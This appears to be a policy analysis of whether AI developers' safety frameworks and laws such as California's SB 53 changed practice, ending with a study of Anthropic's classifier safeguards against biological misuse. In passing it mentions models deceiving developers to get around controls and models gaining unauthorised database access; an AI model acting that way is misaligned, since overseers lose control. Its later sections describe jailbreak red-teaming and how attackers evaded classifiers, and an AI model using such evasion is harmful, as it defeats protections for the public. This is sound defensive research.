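Habryka also accepted that some of the measures were costly. That matters more for the status quo charge than whether Anthropic ever pauses. If the policy made Anthropic finish expensive security work a year earlier, it changed practice even though training never stopped. Habryka's objection is therefore stronger against the view that the policy was a conditional pause than against the view that it improved security. The objection to the second view depends on his claim that Anthropic was planning the work anyway. In the terms used earlier, he was comparing the requirement with planned practice, which the policy itself may have shaped.

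METR and Christiano thought much of the policies' benefit would come this way. METR argued that a developer with such a policy must succeed at the protective measures to keep scaling, and so learns which to prioritise. Christiano expected even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's to create urgency around key protections, and to make a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place quickly enough. People in the field call this a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company give a task more priority than it otherwise would.

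This reply bears more directly on safeguards than the others do. If it is right, engineers get staff and money for security or classifiers that they would otherwise have got later or not at all. METR and Christiano made the argument in autumn 2023, when Anthropic had just adopted its policy and no other company had one, so it was only a prediction.

### Competitor clauses

METR proposed a competitor clause from the outset because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead. In the October 2023 version of its proposal, METR suggested that a developer could in some scenarios continue scaling if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, board and the government that it was invoking the clause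 and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitments worthless. He argued that every company sees itself as the responsible one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they need to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they are preventing a concentration of power. He also doubted that the duty to inform the government would help, because a government that had left companies to protect the world from one another was unlikely to intervene then. Mowshowitz thought that a company in such a position should have to break its policy openly and accept the consequences.

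The clauses that companies adopted differ a good deal:

| Text | What the developer may do | When, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Continue scaling although it is unsafe | Rivals pose unacceptable risks and other remedies have failed; the developer tells staff, board and government |
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions substantially | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
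| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Lower the safeguards it requires | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, and poses a serious risk to the world; Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust the safeguards it requires | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards; OpenAI confirms this, announces the change, judges that it adds no meaningful risk overall, and stays more protective than the rival |

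Anthropic reversed how it counted risk between the first and second versions of its policy. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already gives novices dangerous help with biology. A second unprotected model adds little risk, because anyone who wants that help can get it from the first. Anthropic's first version rejected this reasoning, stating that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to pose a catastrophic risk. The second version accepted it, stating that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had already created the danger, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

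OpenAI's clause keeps a minimum, but the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose that, on the five-point scale used earlier, OpenAI's framework requires level 5 and a rival releases a comparable model at level 2. OpenAI could go down to level 3, but no lower, if it judged that the change added no meaningful risk. The requirement would still have a depth of one level if OpenAI would have matched the rival at level 2 without a framework, but a depth of zero if OpenAI would have stayed at level 3 anyway out of caution.

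OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", since Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and the appendix is still in Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's core commitment to pause, so a clause excusing the company from a pause would now have less effect.

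A competitor clause removes a requirement only if the developer uses it. The clause may even help if the developer would not have accepted the requirement without it. So critics need to show that a rival has triggered the clause, and that the developer has lowered its safeguards in response or can be expected to.

A company's power to rewrite its framework may matter more than any clause in it. A company that wants to relax a commitment because of competition can issue a new version without meeting the conditions that OpenAI or METR attached. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote when version 3.0 came out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. He added that the text had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

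Accounts differ on what the first version promised. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes a commitment by Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. In an interview quoted in a comment on Hubinger's post, Karnofsky said of a promise to pause whatever others did, "That was never the intent". As evidence that Anthropic had been willing to pause alone, another comment cited the first policy's position that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse Anthropic's own. If Anthropic's leaders never expected to pause alone, the pledge had less depth than its wording suggested, though the security and testing requirements could still have had considerable depth.

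### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if critics were right about every framework's text, they would not have shown that frameworks change nothing. The first three steps of their argument are about what developers already do and what the documents say, but the conclusion is about what developers would have done without the frameworks. A company may put a safeguard in place early because it expects a vague rule to become strict, or because its staff take the rule more seriously than the wording requires.

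Karnofsky's explanation of the 2026 revision is evidence against the charge. According to Gallagher, he said that Anthropic had been under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds in the old policy. Crossing one might have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. A policy that required nothing beyond what the company wanted to do would not have created that pressure. But a company could give in to the pressure by underrating its models' capabilities, and so avoid the stronger safeguards altogether. Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

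Some later critics make a different argument that fits this account better. In July 2024, as Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that interfered with returns. Gallagher concludes from the following two years that rules companies write for themselves "converge on the weakest rules". On this view, a framework can require more than a company would otherwise do, but the requirement does not last. Even so, a requirement that lasts two years may bring forward security work that stays in place afterwards.

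Defenders also hoped that published policies would help outsiders press for better ones. Christiano called them a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve, and Hubinger asked readers to push other companies to adopt policies and to make sure those policies contained the right commitments. The criticism described above shows that the policies gave outsiders something to argue about, but not that any company strengthened a safeguard as a result.

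Much of the 2023 debate was about whether the policies would lead to regulation. Christiano thought they would make effective laws more likely, while Campos feared that governments would adopt a weak version and consider the matter settled. Legislators in California and New York later built on the frameworks. If the frameworks made those laws possible, they had a real effect, but they could have had it without changing any company's own safeguards.

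### Evidence that would decide between the two sides

Internal records from before a framework's adoption would be the most direct evidence of whether it changed the developer's plans. If Anthropic's budgets and schedules from early 2023 already had the ASL-3 security measures due by the same date, Habryka would be right to describe them as things the company was planning to do. If the security team's budget and staff grew soon after the policy appeared, and managers cited the policy when they approved the increase, the claim that the policy acts as a forcing function would have much better support. Companies rarely publish such records, and staff accounts are only a partial substitute, since the people who give them often helped to write the policy or have since fallen out with the company.

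Comparing companies can help show whether frameworks led to stronger safeguards. If developers with weak frameworks or none adopted the same safeguards at about the same capability level, the cause is more likely to be something they all share, such as alarming test results or fear of liability. If only companies with specific requirements adopted them, the frameworks probably had an effect, although greater caution at those companies could explain both the stricter rules and the stronger safeguards.

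Removing a requirement can also show whether it was affecting practice. If a developer withdraws a requirement but keeps the safeguard, it evidently has other reasons for the safeguard by then. If the safeguard lapses, the requirement was probably the reason the developer kept it. Competitor clauses allow a similar check. When a rival releases a dangerous model with poor protections, a developer with such a clause can lower its own safeguards and has to decide whether to do so.

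Decisions to hold a model back are the hardest to interpret. If a developer delayed a profitable model because the safeguards its framework required were not ready, that would be strong evidence against the charge, but only if its managers would have released the model without the framework.

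## Later frameworks, adopted under a pledge and then under law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Nine other developers that signed the summit's pledge have published theirs since, and in January 2026 California began requiring one from the largest companies. Outside pressure at least partly explains why these later frameworks exist, but the companies may have written them without changing any of their practices.

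### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The three early adopters were among the signatories and had already published their frameworks, Google DeepMind only four days before the announcement.

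AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In one paragraph, the signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list eight of them. These are the eight items of the July 2023 White House commitments, in the same order. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed the White House list, so for them this paragraph repeated an earlier commitment.

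The rest of the text went further than the White House commitments. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed to monitor how close their models were to the thresholds and to set out in advance what they would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

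Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such rules. The White House commitments had contained nothing comparable for companies such as Amazon and Meta, so the Seoul text could require them to go well beyond their existing practice. But it let the companies choose the thresholds, with input from governments and others they trusted. A company could satisfy the wording by choosing a threshold it did not expect any of its models to reach.

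Many signatories missed the deadline. In December 2025, ten months after the summit in France, eight of the eventual twenty still had no framework that METR counted. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. IBM is the clearest example of a company that was asked for a framework and described what it already did. It had "summarized its existing AI governance practices", which METR did not count as a framework for severe risks.

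Nine of the seventeen signatories other than the three early adopters had published a framework. All twelve developers with a framework had signed the pledge, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published. This pattern suggests the pledge led some companies to write a framework. However, companies already inclined to write one would also have been more willing to sign, and for them the pledge may have affected only the timing.

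### What the later frameworks commit companies to

METR quotes the frameworks at length in its December 2025 comparison. Some of the quoted sentences describe what a company does now, some create a duty, and others state an aim or keep an option open.

| Developer | Wording | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "We use qualitative capability thresholds" to classify models | Describes a present process |
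| Meta | "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Creates a duty |
| Amazon | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold | Creates a duty, but leaves the safeguards open |
| Magic | "We commit to developing detailed dangerous capability evaluations" before deploying frontier coding models | Creates a duty to prepare tests |
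| Google DeepMind | "we outline an exploratory approach" to models that might undermine human control | States an aim, with capability levels that it labels illustrative |
| xAI | The document outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Keeps an option open |

A framework's wording is only a rough guide to what changed. Microsoft could have started using its thresholds the week before it published them, and Amazon's "will apply" could describe what its engineers had done for years. The wording shows how firmly a company has committed itself, but a reader also needs to know what the company did before to judge how far the framework goes beyond existing practice.

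Meta's sentence is the strongest in the table because, unlike Google DeepMind's "may involve", it does not depend on a later decision about whether a pause is appropriate. But it applies only if mitigation fails, and Meta decides whether it has failed.

The frameworks also measure danger against different baselines, which affects how long a duty continues to apply. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, so neither baseline changes as other tools improve. The baseline can change under Amazon's threshold for weapons, which concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and under Meta's framework, which considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

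Suppose a rival releases a free model that gives novices dangerous help with biology, and Amazon and OpenAI then each finish a model that gives the same help. OpenAI's model has reached OpenAI's threshold, because nothing like it existed in 2021, the baseline year. Amazon's model may not have reached Amazon's threshold, if the rival's model counts as an existing tool. Amazon would then have to apply fewer safeguards, without having used a competitor clause or changed its framework. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about "risk creep" applies to thresholds like Amazon's, whose baseline can shift as new tools are released.

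xAI's framework mixes existing practice with firmer limits. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks, xAI wrote that it "currently relies on our basic refusal policy", because outside assessments had put its models below the level of a human professional. For biology and chemistry it set a number: it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on an internal test. That limit is easy to state and to check, at least for xAI. But it measures how often a model refuses, however capable the model is. Its depth depends on how often xAI's models were answering such queries before the company set it, and on whether xAI would have lowered the rate anyway.

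According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, which xAI dropped from the final version released that August. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity evaluations. The thresholds would therefore have started to matter at about the time xAI dropped them, though outsiders cannot tell whether the Grok 4 results prompted the change.

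Cohere's framework differs most from the model proposed in Seoul. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting in it. Cohere set aside autonomy and self-replication because it considered research into their likelihood still immature. Much of the framework probably describes what Cohere would have done without a pledge, because any company that sells language models has commercial and legal reasons to prevent the harms on Cohere's list.

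### Scores for the text of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the documents, in a project of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 percent. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

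The table shows their results alongside how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework. These elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development.

| Developer | Elements found by METR | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
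| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. Six frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements, yet they scored from 18 to 34 percent, because a company can include an element and explain very little about it. The three developers that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29 percent, and the nine that followed averaged 16 percent. G42 ranked third, but SaferAI helped write its framework.

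A developer that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks would score only 54 percent. This combined framework would outscore the median by the most in governance, with 75 percent compared to 20. Each provision is already in some company's framework, so the other companies would find it hard to argue that the provisions are impractical. The combined framework would still do badly on some criteria, such as having a process to discover kinds of risk that a company was not already tracking, where no company scored above 10 percent.

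These figures measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards and research papers because a paper may describe something a company did once and then stopped doing. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers did not assume it was a standing practice. They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and a thin document can score lower than one with weaker practices and a fuller document. A company may also fail to do what it promised. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

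Ratings that cover more than the frameworks rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta a point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also counted other factors, including safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

None of these ratings measures depth, though a higher score for the text does make a company's later conduct easier to check.

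### Laws that require a framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework and comply with it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

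In the European Union, the Code of Practice gives developers a way to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. For harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for weapons and cyberattacks, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

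Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need a yearly independent audit, which no earlier state law required, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The people behind the California law said openly that much of it came from existing practice. The legislature found that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, according to the text printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many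 other frontier companies already followed.

This was partly necessary to get a law passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut models down. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In New York, the same requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. Downs and colleagues described the same pattern in treaties.

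Even so, SB 53 must have placed some burden on companies, because several fought it. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against the bill and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Part of the industry's complaint was that the reporting would be duplicative, which implies that companies already did much of it. OpenAI has since changed its position, and in August 2026 it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

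### What the laws add for a developer with a framework

For companies that already had a framework, California's law mainly changes what happens when they break or rewrite it. A misleading statement about compliance can now lead to civil liability. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. This rule should make it easier to notice changes like OpenAI's removal of its promise on outside access in 2025, which the company did not announce. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised that companies with existing frameworks may also need to make their protocols more specific and combine their policies into a single framework.

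The law also requires some disclosures that went beyond the usual model cards. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. They must also report any incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

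When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it wrote that much of the framework reflected practices it had "followed for years". It welcomed the law because developers would no longer be able to abandon such commitments "quietly". The law still allows a company to weaken or abandon its commitments if it does so openly and explains why.

Anthropic's arrangement also shows how a company can limit which of its commitments become enforceable. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which could go beyond what the law required. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy to be the more comprehensive of the two. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. The law's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic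 risk may still cover what a company writes in a voluntary policy, but it doesn't require the company to carry the policy out.

The EU Code could add more to the content of existing frameworks. In December 2025, METR listed only two of the twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, as covering manipulation. Meta's and G42's covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. A signatory with a framework like Meta's would have to assess manipulation and loss of control and add thresholds for both. Signatories must also define at least one tier that the model has not reached, though they could set that tier very high.

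The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that the laws have had some effect on developers' frameworks. As deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks. The reviewers thought these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing fits the view that the laws prompted the changes, but these companies were often revising their frameworks anyway.

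### What the laws add for a developer without one

A developer that has no framework faces a larger change, at least in principle. Tran argued that SB 53 formalises what a few companies such as Anthropic already do and compels openness from those that have not followed best practices, such as xAI. xAI already had a framework by then, but it had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing. Having to provide a summary of its risk assessments with every new frontier model could be a real change in practice for a company like this.

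The law specifies much less about what the company must do to make its models safe. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity, and then do what it has described. It could address outside assessment, for example, by writing that it seeks one only when its managers see a need, which would commit it to very little. A company without a framework would have to write one and assign people to carry it out, but it could keep the safeguards in it close to those it already used. A critical review published by Stanford Law School, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

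It is also unclear how many such companies the law has reached. Zhu still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, eight months after the law took effect, so none had been added. Some companies without frameworks may fall below the law's limits on revenue or computing power, or may not consider themselves subject to Californian law. The Future of Life Institute noted recent updates from five companies, all of which already had frameworks.

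Illinois's audit requirement is the provision most likely to change practice at both kinds of company. Some developers had already promised outside reviews, but they could decide how often to commission them and what reviewers would see. The law requires an annual audit, which removes at least the choice of whether to have one. The first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

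### California's first year

There is little evidence so far on how SB 53 has worked. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the state would have "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. The state's first summary of the safety incidents that companies have reported is not due until January 2027, and until then the public cannot see how many incidents have been reported.

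*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies are meant to check what the companies say. On this account, starting from existing practice was not a defect in the law, because legislators did not know enough to write technical standards and hoped to learn from what companies disclosed.

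A year after the law passed, however, much of the system for checking companies had yet to be built. The report describes California as just beginning implementation, and still having to choose which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It calls for a stronger system of evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. The choice about detail matters most to whether frameworks go beyond existing practice. A company can comply by writing down what it already does if officials accept general descriptions, but it may have to decide things it had left open if they insist on specific thresholds and safeguards. The report is not an outsider's assessment of the law, because one of its co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the expert group whose work shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic.

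Over the same year, the risks became less hypothetical. The Carnegie report cites models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the report appeared, California released recommendations for going well beyond SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

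The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. In June, CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown power, and concluded that the idea lacked support. The proposals are not yet law. If legislators adopt them, developers in California will have to meet some standards that they did not write and cannot revise.

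## Protections against biological weapons misuse at Anthropic and its rivals

A framework, voluntary or compulsory, changes practice only if a developer does something because of it. The best-documented possible example is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with much stronger protections against biological weapons misuse than its earlier models had. Anthropic's policy had called for such protections since 2023, and one of the people who worked on the policy has since written that the company would not have made them so strong without it. But OpenAI introduced similar protections at almost the same time, so Anthropic might have done the same without a policy.

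### What Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, included a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply the ASL-3 standards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while still working out whether the model needed that standard, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The model clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

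Anthropic's policy required the company to use the new ASL-3 safeguards if it wanted to release Claude Opus 4 in May. Under the policy's rule for cases of doubt, Anthropic could have used its older safeguards only after finishing the assessment and clearing the model. *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic's shorter public explanation, understates the policy's role by describing the use of the new safeguards as a proactive decision that the policy allowed.

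For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added several safeguards to those it already used under ASL-2:

- Classifiers read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information.
- Slower and more powerful classifiers look through conversations afterwards for attacks that got past the first ones.
- Researchers who report a serious way around the protections can earn between $1,500 and $26,000.
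- Outside firms watch forums and black markets for such methods and for leaked access keys.
- Anthropic can adjust the classifiers when someone finds a weakness, often within one to ten days.
- Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vets them by hand.

ASL-3 also had a security half, which Anthropic found much harder to settle.

The new classifiers were narrower than the threshold, at first covering only biological weapons, and were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Biosecurity experts had advised Anthropic that a novice would need a lot of help, which the company took to mean dozens of answers over weeks or months. A novice also can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Anthropic therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections on most questions in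 a field.

The standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might expect protection against every path, or protection that never fails, but judged that the burden of meeting such expectations would be too great for the benefit.

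Anthropic had also made the red-teaming test easier to pass since 2023, when the policy required that world-class experts fail to get dangerous information. By 2025, the policy required only that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe.

Even so, the requirement went well beyond existing practice. When Anthropic committed to it, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". Anthropic had filtered its public model with simpler classifiers since 2023, so the new part was making classifiers withstand a determined attacker.

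### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main tool for preventing this misuse was Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the method four months before the release of Claude Opus 4. The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The developers create more samples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks.

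The developers use the samples to train two language models as classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. The harmless samples matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them the classifiers would block too many students and scientists. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

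The first published results came from two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After what Anthropic estimated was more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts instead of human attackers, using questions about chemical weapons. It refused over 95 percent of the attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

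A later public challenge showed that people could beat the method with enough work. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to do so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed with Claude Opus 4 might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false alarms.

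*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a redesigned system. Attackers had been getting past the old one by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in code that looked innocent on its own. The researchers first built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This was harder to evade but took 50 percent more compute to run. They then reduced the compute by having a small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic for further screening.

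| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Requests refused in ordinary use | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

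A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic found the fewest per attempt in the final version, but the numbers are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

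The drop in wrongful refusals and running costs is much clearer. The final version refused one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals will have been correct, so the share of requests it wrongly refused is even smaller. The 3.5 in the last column is its cost as a percentage of the old classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the old classifiers added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, as the practical version of January 2025 did, the new ones would add less than 1 percent.

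### Karnofsky's account of why it happened

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and he joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would not have become as robust to jailbreaks as it had, for the uses its classifiers target, without something very much like its policy.

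Karnofsky wrote that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on Anthropic to withstand jailbreaks. Documents from 2025 support the connection, as Anthropic was already linking the work to the policy well before he defended the 2026 revision. Sharma and colleagues noted in January 2025 that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. That spring, Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it had spent several months developing and testing its ASL-3 safeguards.

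He put more weight on the work that followed the research. A classifier that works in an experiment offers no protection until engineers build it into the systems that serve customers, and they have to keep it working whenever those systems change. Other staff have to keep it fast and cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and decide who gets an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers. The people involved have different managers and other urgent work, and they do not all agree about what is dangerous.

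Karnofsky thought that normally some of these people would have made the effort and others would not, leaving the protections weak. The policy made robustness a declared company goal and gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of following decisions in many departments that might affect it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had achieved other goals that needed help from across the company, but he considered this one an odd goal for a business and had a strong impression that it got such priority because of the policy.

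The duty to report on the safeguards also seems to have discouraged changes that would increase risk, though it did not prohibit them. Karnofsky recalled that when staff discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, people often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next update.

He was much less sure that the result justified the effort. He thought the researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and that moderate protection on many topics might be better than very strong protection on a few. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, though it was awaiting the results of a large randomised trial it had paid for. His doubts about whether the safeguards were worthwhile slightly strengthen the case that the policy had an effect. If even someone who worked on the policy suspects that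 the company put too much effort into the problem, it is harder to believe that it would have done as much without the policy.

Karnofsky had a stake in the argument. He had helped to design such policies, and he was defending version 3.0, a revision he had led that dropped the commitment to pause. The jailbreak example suited his case, because he believed the policy had worked mainly by setting a public goal that staff would be embarrassed to miss, and a company can keep such a goal without promising to pause. But he also criticized the policy, judging its effect on security mixed and its effect on preparations for ASL-4 harmful. His account is good evidence of how the work got done inside Anthropic, but he could only estimate what the company would have done without the policy.

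### Comparable safeguards at other developers

OpenAI is the best comparison because it faced the same problem in the same months. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI launched its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor that looks for requests related to biological and chemical threats (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*). Yet OpenAI had concluded that neither model reached its High threshold in any category, so its framework did not yet require the safeguards for that level.

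OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that it expected its next models to reach High. It had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on many current models, including o3, and used the experience to improve its monitors and its procedures for human review. OpenAI was thus doing more than its framework required for o3, partly to prepare for what the framework would require later.

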